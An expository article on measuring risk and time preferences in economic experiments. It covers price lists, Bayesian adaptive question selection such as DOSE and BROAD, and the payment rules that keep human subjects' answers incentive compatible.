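# Learning preference parameters under incentive-compatibility constraints in economic experiments

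## What the experimenter wants to know and why the subject's payment matters

In an economic experiment, people make choices that affect how much money they take home. A subject might choose several times between a sure payment and a gamble, with different amounts each time, and collect cash at the end according to those choices. Often the purpose is to measure a preference parameter, a number in a model of choice that describes one person, such as how strongly she dislikes risk or how much less a dollar is worth to her next year than today. Economists studying something else often measure risk attitudes too, because they want to know how risk affects their main results.

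An adaptive experiment, in which later questions depend on earlier answers, can save time by measuring a subject's preferences as precisely as a fixed list of questions would, with far fewer questions. But the answers also determine the subject's pay, and a subject who understands the procedure may see that an untruthful answer now leads to better-paying questions later. Economists and computer scientists have therefore looked for procedures that still need fewer questions but either remove the incentive to answer untruthfully or correct for it.

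### One number for an attitude to risk

A utility function assigns each amount of money a number representing its worth to a particular person. A common choice is x^s, where x is the amount in dollars and s is a positive exponent that varies from person to person. The model assumes that people judge a gamble by its expected utility, which is the sum of the prizes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of winning that prize.

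Consider a coin flip that pays $0 on heads and $1 on tails, the example that Echenique and Prasad use in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019). Since 0^s = 0 and 1^s = 1 for every s, the flip has an expected utility of 1/2 for everyone. People differ in the sure amount that gives them this same utility. That amount is the certainty equivalent, the sum a person finds exactly as good as the gamble, and it solves

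x^s = 1/2, so x = (1/2)^(1/s).

For s = 1 the certainty equivalent is 50 cents, the average prize. This person is risk neutral, meaning she cares only about averages. For s = 0.5 utility is the square root of the amount, and the certainty equivalent is 25 cents. This person is risk averse and would give up half the average prize to avoid the coin flip, because the first 25 cents raise her utility from 0 to 1/2 and it takes the next 75 cents to raise it by as much again. Exponents above 1 describe people who like risk. At s = 2 the certainty equivalent is about 71 cents.

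An experimenter who knows the certainty equivalent x can also solve the equation for s to get s = ln(1/2)/ln(x). This formula gives a value of s for any x between 0 and 1, even if the person's choices do not follow the model, so the experimenter can use one certainty equivalent to measure s but not to test the model.

### The multiple price list

Experimenters commonly find the certainty equivalent with a multiple price list, a series of choices between a fixed lottery and a sure amount that rises with each row. The nine-row list below is for the coin flip and shows the choices of two people who follow the model.

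| Sure amount | Choice at s = 0.5 | Choice at s = 1 | Value of s at which a person is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | coin flip | coin flip | 0.30 |
| 20 cents | coin flip | coin flip | 0.43 |
| 30 cents | sure amount | coin flip | 0.58 |
| 40 cents | sure amount | coin flip | 0.76 |
| 50 cents | sure amount | either | 1.00 |
| 60 cents | sure amount | sure amount | 1.36 |
| 70 cents | sure amount | sure amount | 1.94 |
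| 80 cents | sure amount | sure amount | 3.11 |
| 90 cents | sure amount | sure amount | 6.58 |

The person with s = 0.5 switches to the sure amount at 30 cents, so her certainty equivalent lies between 20 and 30 cents and her s between 0.43 and 0.58. The list gives only an interval for s, and equal steps in money correspond to very unequal steps in s. A switch at 90 cents, for example, places s anywhere from 3.1 to 6.6. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2006), in *Elicitation using multiple price list formats*, count this coarseness as a main disadvantage of price lists, along with some sensitivity to how the experimenter frames the table. They count transparency and simple incentives to tell the truth as advantages. A finer grid narrows the interval but requires more rows.

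Echenique and Prasad trace the method to Hans Binswanger, who offered villagers in rural India a menu of coin tosses (*Attitudes toward Risk*, 1980). The options ranged from a sure 50 rupees to a toss for nothing or 200 rupees, with tosses such as 30 or 150 rupees in between. Each villager picked one, which placed him or her in a range of risk aversion.

The version most economists know comes from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). Each of its ten rows offers a choice between a safer lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize in each lottery rises from 1/10 in the top row to certainty in the bottom row. Subjects start with the safer lottery and switch to the riskier one further down. Holt and Laury write utility as x^(1-r), so their r is 1 - s. A risk-neutral subject makes four safe choices.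 Six safe choices put r between 0.41 and 0.68, so a subject with s = 0.5 should make six. About two thirds of their subjects made more than four safe choices, even with prizes of a few dollars.

### Why economists pay for answers

Nobody can check a subject's stated certainty equivalent against the facts. If the subject's payment doesn't depend on her answer, she loses nothing by being careless or boastful. The experimenter therefore draws one row of the list at random and carries out the choice the subject made there. Someone who prefers 40 cents to the coin flip, but ticks the coin flip, will get the coin flip if that row is drawn.

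Binswanger turned to real payments after his interviews proved unreliable. He first surveyed villagers about hypothetical gambles to find their certainty equivalents, but two of the interviewers obtained substantially different figures from the same respondents. When he assigned these two interviewers to separate groups in the paid game, the groups' results did not differ significantly. He also asked people in two villages how they would choose at the 50-rupee level before they had played for such stakes. Their predictions were far more scattered than the choices they later made for money.

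Holt and Laury tested the effect of payment by multiplying all prizes by 20, so that the riskier lottery paid $77 or $2, and asking subjects to choose both with and without real payment. About 40 percent of subjects made six or more safe choices when the original small prizes were paid in cash, and about 40 percent did when the large prizes were hypothetical. When the large prizes were paid in cash, about 62 percent did. People who only imagined the large stakes failed to foresee how cautious real ones would make them. The result also counts against x^s as a model for all stakes, because under that function multiplying every prize by 20 should not change people's choices. Holt and Laury never asked the small-stakes questions without payment, so we can't tell from their data whether a few real dollars make a difference.

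Newer evidence suggests that payment may matter less. *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments* (2023) reports that tying payment to the task did not significantly change how private investors, professional investors and students behaved in four standard risk tasks. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, argues that such comparisons don't show whether payment matters in most modern experiments, which measure the effect of an intervention. But Fitzgerald accepts them as fully informative for experiments that only measure a preference, which is the task here. If unpaid answers were reliably as good as paid ones, an experimenter could ask adaptive questions for free, and no subject could make money by steering them. The evidence is too divided to assume this, and economists still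 expect subjects to be paid.

### Why subjects may know the procedure

Economists also refuse to lie to their subjects. Hertwig and Ortmann (2001), in *Experimental practices in economics*, describe performance-based payment and the ban on deception as rigorously enforced standards in economics, and contrast them with looser practice in psychology. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* presents the usual defence of the ban, that it protects a public good. All experimenters depend on subjects who believe the instructions, and one laboratory that deceives its subjects may damage that trust for the others.

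In an adaptive experiment, the ban on deception means that the experimenter cannot tell subjects that everyone gets the same questions when they do not, or announce one payment rule and apply another. Echenique and Prasad interpret the norm more strictly, as requiring that subjects know as much as possible about the design. Many economists count only false statements as deception and tolerate silence about some details, so an experimenter might leave the rule for choosing questions unmentioned. But silence seems an unreliable way to keep the rule secret, because a subject who turns down a sure amount and immediately sees a larger one may work it out, and former subjects can tell future ones. It is therefore safer to design the experiment as if subjects knew everything about it.

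### Fewer questions by halving the range

Most rows of a price list are unnecessary for any given person. With the nine rows above, the experimenter could start in the middle and ask the subject with s = 0.5 to choose between 50 cents and the coin flip. She takes the 50 cents. Someone who prefers 50 cents to the flip also prefers 60, 70, 80 and 90 cents to it, so this one answer settles five rows. She also prefers 30 cents to the flip, which settles the 40-cent row too. She prefers the flip to 20 cents, which also settles the 10-cent row. After three questions the experimenter knows that her certainty equivalent lies between 20 and 30 cents, which is what the full list would have shown after nine.

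A list of n rows leaves n + 1 places where the certainty equivalent can lie, and each well-chosen question rules out about half of those that remain. The search therefore needs log2(n + 1) questions, rounded up. A list in steps of one cent, with 99 rows, needs 7 questions, and a list in steps of a tenth of a cent, with 999 rows, needs 10. Doubling the precision doubles the length of the list but adds only one question to the search.

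A halving search misses some information that a full list reveals. In Holt and Laury's first small-stakes task, 28 of 212 subjects switched to the riskier lottery and later switched back, a pattern that no single switching point can explain. A halving search skips the questions that would identify these subjects. A mistaken answer to the first question also sends the search into the wrong half of the range.

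In computer science, halving is a simple case of active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gave the version that best fits experiments. The learner tries to identify an unknown set by picking any item and asking whether it belongs to the set, which is called a membership query. Earlier work had usually assumed that the learner receives labelled examples it did not choose. In a price list, the unknown set is all the sure amounts that the subject prefers to the coin flip, and "40 cents or the flip?" asks whether 40 cents is in that set.

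A learner who can choose the questions freely may not need fewer of them. Angluin describes a case in which the unknown set contains one of N items and the items have no useful order. Each "no" eliminates a single item, so the learner may need N - 1 questions. Halving works on a price list because more money is always better, so the preferred amounts form an unbroken range with one unknown boundary.

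### Truthful and strategic answers

Computer scientists usually assume that whoever answers the queries answers them correctly. A person who labels photographs for a fixed wage gains nothing by mislabeling one to influence which photograph comes next. But an experimental subject whose payment depends on their answers may have a reason to answer falsely, if doing so leads to later questions that pay more.

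A truthful answer is the option the subject would choose if that question were the only one and the experimenter were certain to pay for it. A strategic answer is an untruthful one that she gives because it raises her expected utility from the whole experiment's payment. She need not be dishonest in the ordinary sense, since she is choosing what serves her best under the payment rules in the instructions.

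A procedure is incentive compatible if no subject can gain by answering untruthfully. In the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy (2026) describes the aim as having subjects make each decision "as if in isolation". Formally, if m is a complete set of answers, m* is the truthful set, and P(m) is the payment that m leads to, which is usually random, Healy requires that every subject, whatever her preferences, likes P(m*) at least as well as P(m) for every m, and strictly better whenever m contains an untruthful answer. The strict part goes beyond what economists often require of auctions or voting rules, where the outcome matters and a lie that leaves the liar no worse off may do no damage. Experimenters need it because they want the answers themselves, and they have no reason to believe a subject who loses nothing by lying.

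A fast procedure cannot always be fully incentive compatible. Echenique and Prasad therefore also use an approximate form, which requires that the possible gain from untruthful answers stay, with high probability, below a bound the experimenter sets in advance. If the bound is a fraction of a cent, most subjects would hardly bother to look for the gain.

When the rows of a price list are fixed, an answer in one row affects only what the subject receives if the experimenter draws that row. Under halving, the answer also determines which rows come next. If the subject with s = 0.5 claims to prefer the coin flip to 50 cents, the search offers her amounts above 50 cents instead of below. Echenique and Prasad show that drawing one of the asked questions at random for payment does not make halving incentive compatible, and Healy warns that letting one question depend on the answer to another is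 generally not incentive compatible.

The conflict arises because halving saves time by skipping questions whose answers the experimenter can already infer, and these include the ones the subject would most like to be paid for. Suppose the experimenter knows that the subject would take 50 cents over the coin flip. Asking whether she would take 90 cents would teach the experimenter nothing, so an efficient search skips that question. For the subject it is the best question on the list, because if it were asked and drawn for payment, she would receive 90 cents.

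## How an adaptive experiment chooses the next question

A halving search cannot recover from a mistaken answer. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) point to the same weakness in some adaptive questionnaires that market researchers use to learn which product features people value. These questionnaires treat answers as exact, so response errors affect later questions.

Bayesian adaptive design avoids this by never ruling out a candidate value completely. Each answer makes some values more probable and others less, and the experimenter then asks the question she expects to learn the most from. We assume for now that subjects make mistakes but never answer strategically.

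### The loop

Before the first question, the experimenter writes down a model of choice, such as the utility function x^s, and a prior that assigns a probability to each candidate value of s. The prior can come from earlier studies or spread the probability evenly over a plausible range.

She also needs a rule for errors. The simplest is a fixed error rate: with some probability, say 10 percent, the subject picks the option she likes less, however much worse it is. Many economists prefer the logit rule, under which the chance of picking option A over option B is

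P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(-μ(V(A) - V(B)))).

V(A) and V(B) are the expected utilities of the two options, and μ measures how consistent the subject's choices are. At μ = 0 she chooses at random, and she makes fewer mistakes as μ increases. Under the logit rule, mistakes also become rarer as the difference between V(A) and V(B) grows.

A computer then scores every question the experimenter could ask. The usual score is the expected information gain, which for a question q is

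I(q) = Σ_k Σ_a p_k · L_k(a) · log2( L_k(a) / P(a) ).

Here p_k is the current probability of candidate value k, L_k(a) is the chance that a subject with that value gives answer a, and P(a) = Σ_k p_k · L_k(a) is the overall chance of that answer. The score is high when the probable candidate values imply different answers. If the chance of each answer is the same for every candidate value, every ratio equals 1, every logarithm equals 0, and the score is 0 because the answer would reveal nothing about s. The score equals the expected fall in entropy, the standard measure of the experimenter's uncertainty about s. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from an error-free yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely.

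The subject answers the question with the highest score. The computer then uses Bayes' rule to update each p_k to p_k · L_k(a) / P(a) and scores the questions again with the new probabilities. This repeats for a set number of questions or until the estimate is precise enough. *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2018) uses a version called Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) in a large survey, asking each person ten questions about risk and ten about time.

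This procedure looks only one question ahead. An optimal procedure would compare whole sequences of questions, since a question that reveals little now might make a later one more informative. But Ray (2015), in *Efficient Methods for Empirical Tests of Behavioural Economics Theories*, notes that finding the best sequence, or even one close to it, is computationally intractable in general, so experimenters settle for the best next question.

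### One update by hand

In the earlier example of a coin flip for $0 or $1, suppose s can only be 0.5, 1 or 2, with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and subjects err 10 percent of the time. The experimenter can ask "40 cents or the flip?" or "60 cents or the flip?"

Only a subject with s = 0.5 prefers 40 cents to the flip, so the 40-cent question divides the prior evenly. The chance that the subject takes the money is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Whatever her s, she gives her preferred answer with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, which makes the score

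I(40 cents) = 0.9 × log2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits.

At 60 cents, only a subject with s = 2 still prefers the flip. The chance that the subject takes the money is now 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the score is

I(60 cents) = 0.8 × [0.9 × log2(0.9/0.74) + 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.26)] + 0.2 × [0.9 × log2(0.9/0.26) + 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.74)] = 0.36 bits.

The experimenter therefore asks the 40-cent question. The table shows how either answer changes the probabilities.

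| s | Certainty equivalent | Prior | Chance of taking 40 cents | Probability if she takes 40 cents | Probability if she takes the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 cents | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 50 cents | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 71 cents | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Without errors, the 40-cent question would provide exactly 1 bit of information, and the highest-scoring question would always be the one that comes closest to splitting the probability in half. So this method becomes the halving search when the error rate is zero and the prior is even.

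Suppose the subject takes the 40 cents. In the next round, the 40-cent question scores 0.21 bits and the 60-cent question scores 0.09, so the best choice is to repeat the 40-cent question, which a halving search would never do. Chapman and colleagues barred repeats in their survey, although they note that repeats would help measure a subject's consistency.

Now suppose that the subject has s = 1 and took the 40 cents by mistake. When she is asked the same question again, she takes the flip, and the two answers cancel exactly, returning the probabilities to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If she also takes the flip the third time she is asked, s = 1 becomes the most probable value at 0.54. The mistake therefore used up two questions, the one she got wrong and the one that cancelled it.

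The logit rule assigns that mistake a higher probability. For a subject with s = 1, 40 cents gives only 0.1 less utility than the flip, so with μ = 10 she would choose it 27 percent of the time. After one "40 cents" answer, the probability that s = 1 would then be 0.17 instead of 0.06. The choice of error rule affects how fast the experimenter becomes confident, and it can change which question comes next.

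### Telling theories apart

Sometimes the experimenter cares less about the exact value of a parameter than about which theory describes the subject. Someone who avoids a gamble might dislike risk in general, as the utility function x^s implies when s is below 1, or dislike losses in particular, as in prospect theory. To tell such theories apart, Ray uses a different score, which Golovin and co-authors introduced in computer science in 2010, and calls the resulting method BROAD (Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Designs).

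To compute the score, the experimenter starts with the full pattern of answers that each theory, with particular parameter values, predicts for all the possible questions. She adds copies of each pattern with some answers flipped, to represent mistakes, and puts the original and its copies into one group. She needs to identify the subject's group but not the subject's particular mistakes, so she links only patterns from different groups. Each link's weight is the product of the two patterns' probabilities. An answer rules out the patterns that conflict with it and cuts all their links. The best question is the one expected to cut the most weight.

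Ray gives an example in which halving does badly at this task, shown here with 100 yes-or-no questions. Theory A predicts "no" to every question, except that the subject will slip on exactly one of the first 99. Theory B predicts "yes" only to question 100. There are therefore 99 possible answer patterns under theory A and one under theory B. If all 100 patterns are equally likely, question 100 alone shows which theory is correct. But halving considers only how many patterns each question is expected to eliminate, and all 100 questions are equal by that measure. It may ask them in order and need about 50 on average, most of which only show where the slip did not occur.

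Ranking the questions by the average number of links they cut gives a different order. There are 99 links, each joining a pattern of theory A to the single pattern of theory B. Question 100 cuts all of them whichever way the subject answers. Question 1 cuts about two on average, because it cuts one link if the answer is "no", which has a probability of 99 percent, and all 99 if the answer is "yes".

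The performance guarantee depends on adaptive submodularity, a form of diminishing returns: the weight a question is expected to cut never increases as more answers come in. A question that looks useless now therefore cannot become decisive later, so an experimenter who always asks the best next question cannot do too much worse than one who follows the best possible plan. Ray proves that the expected number of questions is at most (2 ln(1/p) + 1) times the minimum, where p is the prior probability of the least likely pattern. Halving has a similar guarantee when subjects make no errors and every pattern counts as its own theory, but loses it when patterns are grouped into theories. Information gain, computed on the theories, also lacks such a guarantee. Ray constructs a case with n patterns in which it needs on the order of n/log(n) times as many questions as necessary, because some questions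 reveal little alone but a great deal together.

For p = 1/1000 the bound is about 15, which would be a loose but real limit. With independent errors, however, p becomes the probability of the least likely combination of a theory and a set of mistakes. Ray's experiment had 31,626 possible questions, and if a subject can err on each with a probability of 5 percent, p is so small that the bound exceeds the number of questions and guarantees nothing. Ray also used a faster approximation of the score, because the groups are too large to list in full. The practical case for BROAD therefore depends on simulations.

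Diminishing returns make it faster to choose the next question, because a question's score from an earlier round is an upper limit on its score now. The computer can rescore the questions in order, starting with the highest old score, and stop once the best new score exceeds all the remaining old ones. The speed matters when a subject is waiting at the screen.

Ray simulated subjects who followed one of six theories: expected value, expected utility with a power function, two versions of prospect theory, and two theories in which people weigh the mean, variance and skewness of a lottery. Each question offered two lotteries, with possible losses of up to $20 and gains of up to $50. In each of 1,000 runs, a simulated subject with a known theory answered 30 questions, and Ray checked whether that theory came out most probable. The simulated subjects made errors at rates of 5, 10 and 20 percent.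 At these rates, even asking all 31,626 questions would have identified the right theory only 91, 90 and 88 percent of the time, respectively.

Asking questions at random worked better than halving or always picking the question expected to improve the final guess most. Cutting links was more accurate than information gain at the lower error rates and about as accurate when the error rate was 20 percent. Most of the improvement came within the first 5 to 20 questions. For an experimenter who already uses information gain, the benefit of switching to cutting links therefore seems modest and depends on subjects making few errors.

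Some theories are hard to tell apart whichever score is used. After 50 questions, the method correctly classified nearly all the simulated subjects who followed expected value or power utility. But it misclassified 41 percent of those who followed cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory, as followers of the original, and 40 percent of those who followed one of the mean-variance theories as people who care only about expected value. A person who gives variance almost no weight chooses almost exactly like someone who ignores it, so further questions add little.

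Ray also put 30 questions to each of 57 real subjects. Expected value was the best fit for 17 of them, the two versions of prospect theory for 25, the mean-variance theories for 15, and power utility for none. *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (2020) reports that 30 choices are enough to classify most subjects reliably under expected value or prospect theory. The simulations suggest that a few of the 17 may be mean-variance subjects whom the method misclassified as expected-value subjects.

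### How much adaptive questions improve estimates

Chapman and colleagues tested DOSE on a version of prospect theory with a separate parameter for losses. A gain of x dollars has utility x^ρ, where ρ corresponds to s, and a loss of x dollars has utility -λx^ρ. A subject with λ = 2 minds losing a dollar twice as much as she enjoys winning one. In every question, the subject chose between a 50-50 lottery and a sure amount, and one of the three payoffs was always zero to keep the arithmetic easy.

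The first test used 120 students who had already answered the same 140 questions in two laboratory experiments. The computer picked questions in the order DOSE would have chosen, looked up the student's answer to each, and updated the estimate. After 20 questions, the estimates differed from those based on all 140 by 12 percent on average. With 20 questions in random order, the difference was 21 to 22 percent. Random order needed about 45 questions to do as well for loss aversion and 55 for risk aversion. Both orders used the same statistical method, so the gap comes from the choice of questions. All these figures look somewhat better than they would in a comparison with the students' true parameters, because the 20 answers are part of the 140.

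A second test used 10,000 simulated subjects whose true parameters were known. Each answered DOSE questions, filled in two multiple price lists, and chose one lottery from a menu of six.

| Method | Average error, loss aversion | Average error, risk aversion | Rank correlation with true risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOSE, 10 questions | 21% | 21% | 0.66 |
| DOSE, 20 questions | 15% | 15% | 0.79 |
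| Multiple price lists | 36% | 37% | 0.45 |
| Lottery menu | – | 35% | 0.28 |

*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) repeats the claim, based on these figures, that DOSE is about twice as accurate as established methods. Only some of this advantage comes from adaptively ordering the questions. The rest comes from better treatment of mistakes, because the simulated subjects chose by the same utility function and made mistakes by the same logit rule that DOSE assumed, while the price lists had no comparable way of allowing for mistakes.

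DOSE faces a harder test with real people, whose true parameters are unknown. In the spring of 2015, the polling company YouGov gave the two ten-question DOSE modules and some ordinary price lists to a representative sample of 2,000 American adults, with real payments. About six months later, 1,465 of them answered the same survey again. A good measurement should give similar results both times. The correlation between the two waves was 0.45 for risk aversion, 0.40 for loss aversion and 0.47 for patience. For the price lists, it was 0.29 and 0.26 for risk, and 0.28 and 0.20 for patience.

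Stability alone doesn't prove that a method is accurate, because people may misunderstand it in the same way twice. The link with cognitive ability is more persuasive evidence. Under DOSE, people with higher scores on a short reasoning test were less averse to risk, with a correlation of -0.21. With the price lists, the correlation was -0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Among people whose DOSE answers were consistent, Chapman and colleagues found a clear negative correlation with the price lists as well. This suggests that careless answers had hidden a real relationship in the price-list data.

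DOSE was also faster than the price lists. The median respondent finished its ten risk questions in 115 seconds, including instructions, but took 259 seconds to read the price-list instructions and complete the first list. People with low reasoning scores took longer than others on the price lists but not on DOSE.

The survey found that about half of Americans are loss tolerant, with λ below 1. The median was 0.98, whereas laboratory studies usually find values around 2. The same method, DOSE, gave a median of 1.99 among 439 laboratory subjects, most of them students, so the difference appears to come from the people rather than the method.

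### Other adaptive methods

Toubia, whose earlier work had described how errors spread, later worked with Evgeniou, Johnson and colleagues to develop a method for measuring risk and time preferences that accounts for response errors. *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences* (2013) also uses the way parameters vary across the population to improve the estimate for each person. If most people are moderately risk averse, a few erratic answers shouldn't convince the experimenter that a subject is an extreme case. The method's score for choosing questions differs a little from information gain and, according to Ray, favours questions that make the probability distribution fall off most steeply around the current best estimate. Chapman and colleagues consider the method very similar to DOSE.

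Imai and Camerer applied the DOSE loop to time preferences in 2018. Each subject divided a budget between an earlier and a later date, and the computer chose the dates, the size of the budget and the return for waiting. To compare models of impatience, they replaced information gain with the link-cutting score. Chapman and colleagues credit them with separating the models faster and more precisely than earlier research, using participants recruited online. Ray had run a smaller experiment of this kind with 40 students and found little support for present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. Most students fitted a flexible form of hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience declines as the delay grows, and the next largest group fitted ordinary exponential discounting.

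Paninski, in *Design of experiments via information theory*, proved an early theorem on the effectiveness of choosing each trial by information gain. Drake, Payró and colleagues, in *Research and Software*, study the Bayesian Adaptive Choice Experiment (BACE), which applies information gain to economic choices. They give sufficient conditions for the estimates to converge on the subject's true parameters, and show that the estimates converge significantly faster than with random questions. When subjects make no errors, the estimates converge at the highest possible rate. This fits the price-list example, since an error-free choice between two options yields at most one bit, and no method can gain information faster than a search that gets a full bit from every question.

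Drake and colleagues also identify a bias in studies that pool everyone's answers to estimate the average preference. An inconsistent person's choices look partly random, so they carry little weight in the pooled estimate. If inconsistent people also have different preferences, the estimated average is wrong. BACE avoids this by estimating each person's parameters separately. The bias could matter in a study like Chapman and colleagues' survey of 2,000 people, in which loss tolerance and cognitive ability are correlated.

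Until recently, experimenters using these methods had to write much of the software themselves. *Bayesian Adaptive Choice Experiment (BACE)* now provides a package that works inside common survey platforms such as Qualtrics. The researcher supplies the model, the prior and the possible questions.

Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, combine general-purpose software for Bayesian calculation with a platform for large online experiments. Exact Bayesian updating is often too slow between two questions, so their system uses fast approximations. It can also add a second term to the information gain that favors or penalizes items for other reasons, for instance to avoid those that take people too long. They tested the approach in simulations and with 200 participants. In an experiment that measured ability, adaptive selection reduced the number of test items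 by 30 to 40 percent. In another that compared several treatments, it identified the most effective one up to three times as accurately as a fixed design. Neither experiment measured preferences, so the results show that the approach works in real time but are weak evidence of how many questions it would save in a study of risk attitudes.

Adaptive data also complicate the later analysis, because standard formulas for margins of error usually assume that earlier answers did not influence which questions came later. *Bernstein–von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, Bayesian margins of error remain valid for adaptive data in large samples and depend little on the prior, for a broad class of linear models with normally distributed noise. This is reassuring for studies with many observations, but ten questions per subject do not provide a large sample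 for any one subject.

### Where it goes wrong with honest subjects

Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the candidates the experimenter has listed. In the three-value example, a subject with s = 0.7 has a certainty equivalent of 37 cents, so she prefers both 40 and 60 cents to the coin flip, as would a subject with s = 0.5. As she answers more questions, the probability of s = 0.5 approaches 1, even though that value is wrong. A finer grid solves this problem, but the same thing happens if no version of the model describes the subject.

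Chapman and colleagues tested how much it matters if DOSE assumes the wrong utility function. In their simulations, DOSE chose questions assuming exponential utility, while the simulated subjects had power utility. The rank correlation between estimated and true risk aversion fell only from 0.79 to 0.75. Reanalysing the same answers with the correct function gave estimates as accurate as if DOSE had used that function from the start. In the American survey, the share of loss-tolerant people was between 46 and 53 percent under three utility functions.

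Such a repair works only if the answers contain the necessary information. All the lotteries in the survey had 50-50 odds, so no later analysis of the answers can show whether people overrate small probabilities. An adaptive experiment is more likely to have this problem than a fixed one, because it concentrates on questions that are informative under the assumed model and skips those whose answers might have contradicted it. Asking every subject a few fixed questions as well would be an easy safeguard.

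A wrong prior does less harm, as long as it gives the true value some probability. With a 10 percent error rate, each answer that separates two candidates multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of the one it fits. Even if the prior favours the wrong candidate by 99 to 1, three correct answers are enough to reverse the order. Chapman and colleagues found that an even prior selected questions almost as well as one built from the subjects' actual parameters. But a value with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the subject answers. The study's prior for patience assumed that nobody values a later dollar more than an earlier one, so it could estimate a subject who likes to postpone rewards as perfectly patient at most.

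Unlike in a halving search, early errors can be corrected, but correcting them uses up questions. In a ten-question experiment, one mistake and the answer needed to cancel it take up a fifth of the total. The preferences of very careless subjects remain hard to measure. Among the least consistent simulated subjects, DOSE lost its advantage over the price lists and the lottery menu with ten questions but kept it with 20. The consistency parameter μ is also hard to estimate from so few answers, and its correlation between the two waves of the survey was only 0.22. An experimenter who assumes too few errors will trust early answers too much and overstate the precision of her estimates.

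Both error rules also treat mistakes as accidents that later answers can correct, but a subject who answers strategically does so deliberately and will continue for as long as it raises their earnings. Chapman and colleagues accept that adaptive designs are generally not incentive compatible but consider this a minor concern in practice. Ray took the problem seriously, running a treatment that invited subjects to manipulate the questions and suggesting that subjects be paid for a choice drawn from the full list of possible questions instead of from those they answered.

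## Paying for one randomly chosen question when all questions are fixed in advance

Payment rules are easiest to analyse when the experimenter fixes every question beforehand, as in an ordinary price list. Even then, paying for every answer can distort choices.

### Why paying for every answer distorts choices

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage imagined a man on a hot day who would like a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Suppose he picks the swim over the shower and knows that he will get it. If he is then offered the shower or the beer, he is choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. He may well take the beer, although he ranks the shower higher. Savage credited W. Allen Wallis with the remedy, in which the man ranks all three, someone draws two of them at random, and he gets whichever of the two he ranked higher.

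The same problem arises when the rewards are money. In an example from Healy, two players each choose left or right and earn $1 each if they match. The experimenter also offers each player $1 for correctly guessing what the other will do. A player who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other will go left would answer "left" in either task if only one counted. If both count, answering "left" twice pays $2 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, while playing left and guessing that the other will go right pays $1 for certain. With s = 0.5, answering both truthfully gives an expected utility of 0.6 × √2 ≈ 0.85, and the false guess raises it to 1. Anyone with this belief and s below about 0.74 would hedge in this way, and the experimenter would record the wrong belief.

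Healy describes two more distortions, using an experiment that combines five Holt-Laury choices with a game in which the subject divides $100 between herself and a stranger. The first is a wealth effect. If she keeps $90, she may worry less about losing a couple of dollars on a lottery. The second is a portfolio effect. Good luck in some of the five lotteries tends to offset bad luck in the others, so the risky options look safer as a group than they do individually.

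Paying for every question is still incentive compatible if the subject prefers the bundle made up of her favourite option from each question to any other bundle she could choose. That is a strong assumption, but experimenters have often relied on it. Of 59 experiments that Healy counted in leading journals around 2011, 27 had a single task, 18 paid for every task and only eight paid for one task drawn at random.

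### Why random problem selection works

Random problem selection avoids bundles, since the subject receives only one thing. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy worked out exactly what it requires in *Incentives in Experiments* (2018). Their model has a finite set of objects, which can be sums of money, lotteries or slices of pizza. Each question asks the subject to pick one object from a subset. She has a ranking of the objects, and the experimenter wants to learn her favourite in each subset.

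However, her payment depends on a random draw, such as a die roll, and her ranking of the objects doesn't determine how she ranks random payments. If we assume only that she ranks guaranteed payments the way she ranks the objects themselves, no payment rule is incentive compatible for an experiment with more than one question.

The missing assumption is monotonicity, which means that a subject prefers one random payment to another if it gives her something at least as good for every possible draw and something better for at least one. An example uses three rows of the price list for the coin flip between $0 and $1, and a subject with s = 0.5, whose certainty equivalent is 25 cents.

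| Row drawn | Payment if she answers truthfully | Payment if she lies in the 40-cent row |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents or the flip | coin flip | coin flip |
| 40 cents or the flip | 40 cents | coin flip |
| 60 cents or the flip | 60 cents | 60 cents |

The lie changes her payment only in the 40-cent row, and for the worse, so by monotonicity she prefers to tell the truth. The same argument holds for any number of questions and lies, because each lie replaces her favourite with something worse in its own row and does not change the other rows. The argument would fail if her answer about 40 cents affected which rows came next.

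The proof uses no probabilities, so it holds even if the subject suspects that the die is loaded, as long as she believes that every row could come up. It also does not require her to maximise expected utility, only to have monotonic preferences over random payments.

### Which other payment rules work

An experimenter can sometimes pay for a question the subject was not asked, because her other answers reveal what she would choose. Suppose she chooses from {x, y}, {y, z} and {x, z}, and is never indifferent. If she picks x over both y and z, x must be her favourite of the three. Any consistent set of answers identifies a favourite in the same way, so the experimenter always learns what she would choose from {x, y, z}.

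Azrieli, Chambers and Healy call a set surely identified if truthful answers reveal the subject's favourite object in it, whatever her ranking. A set is surely identified exactly when, for every pair of objects in it, some question offers both and nothing from outside the set. With only the questions {x, y} and {y, z}, the set {x, y, z} is not surely identified, because a subject who picks x from the first and z from the second has not revealed which of those two she prefers.

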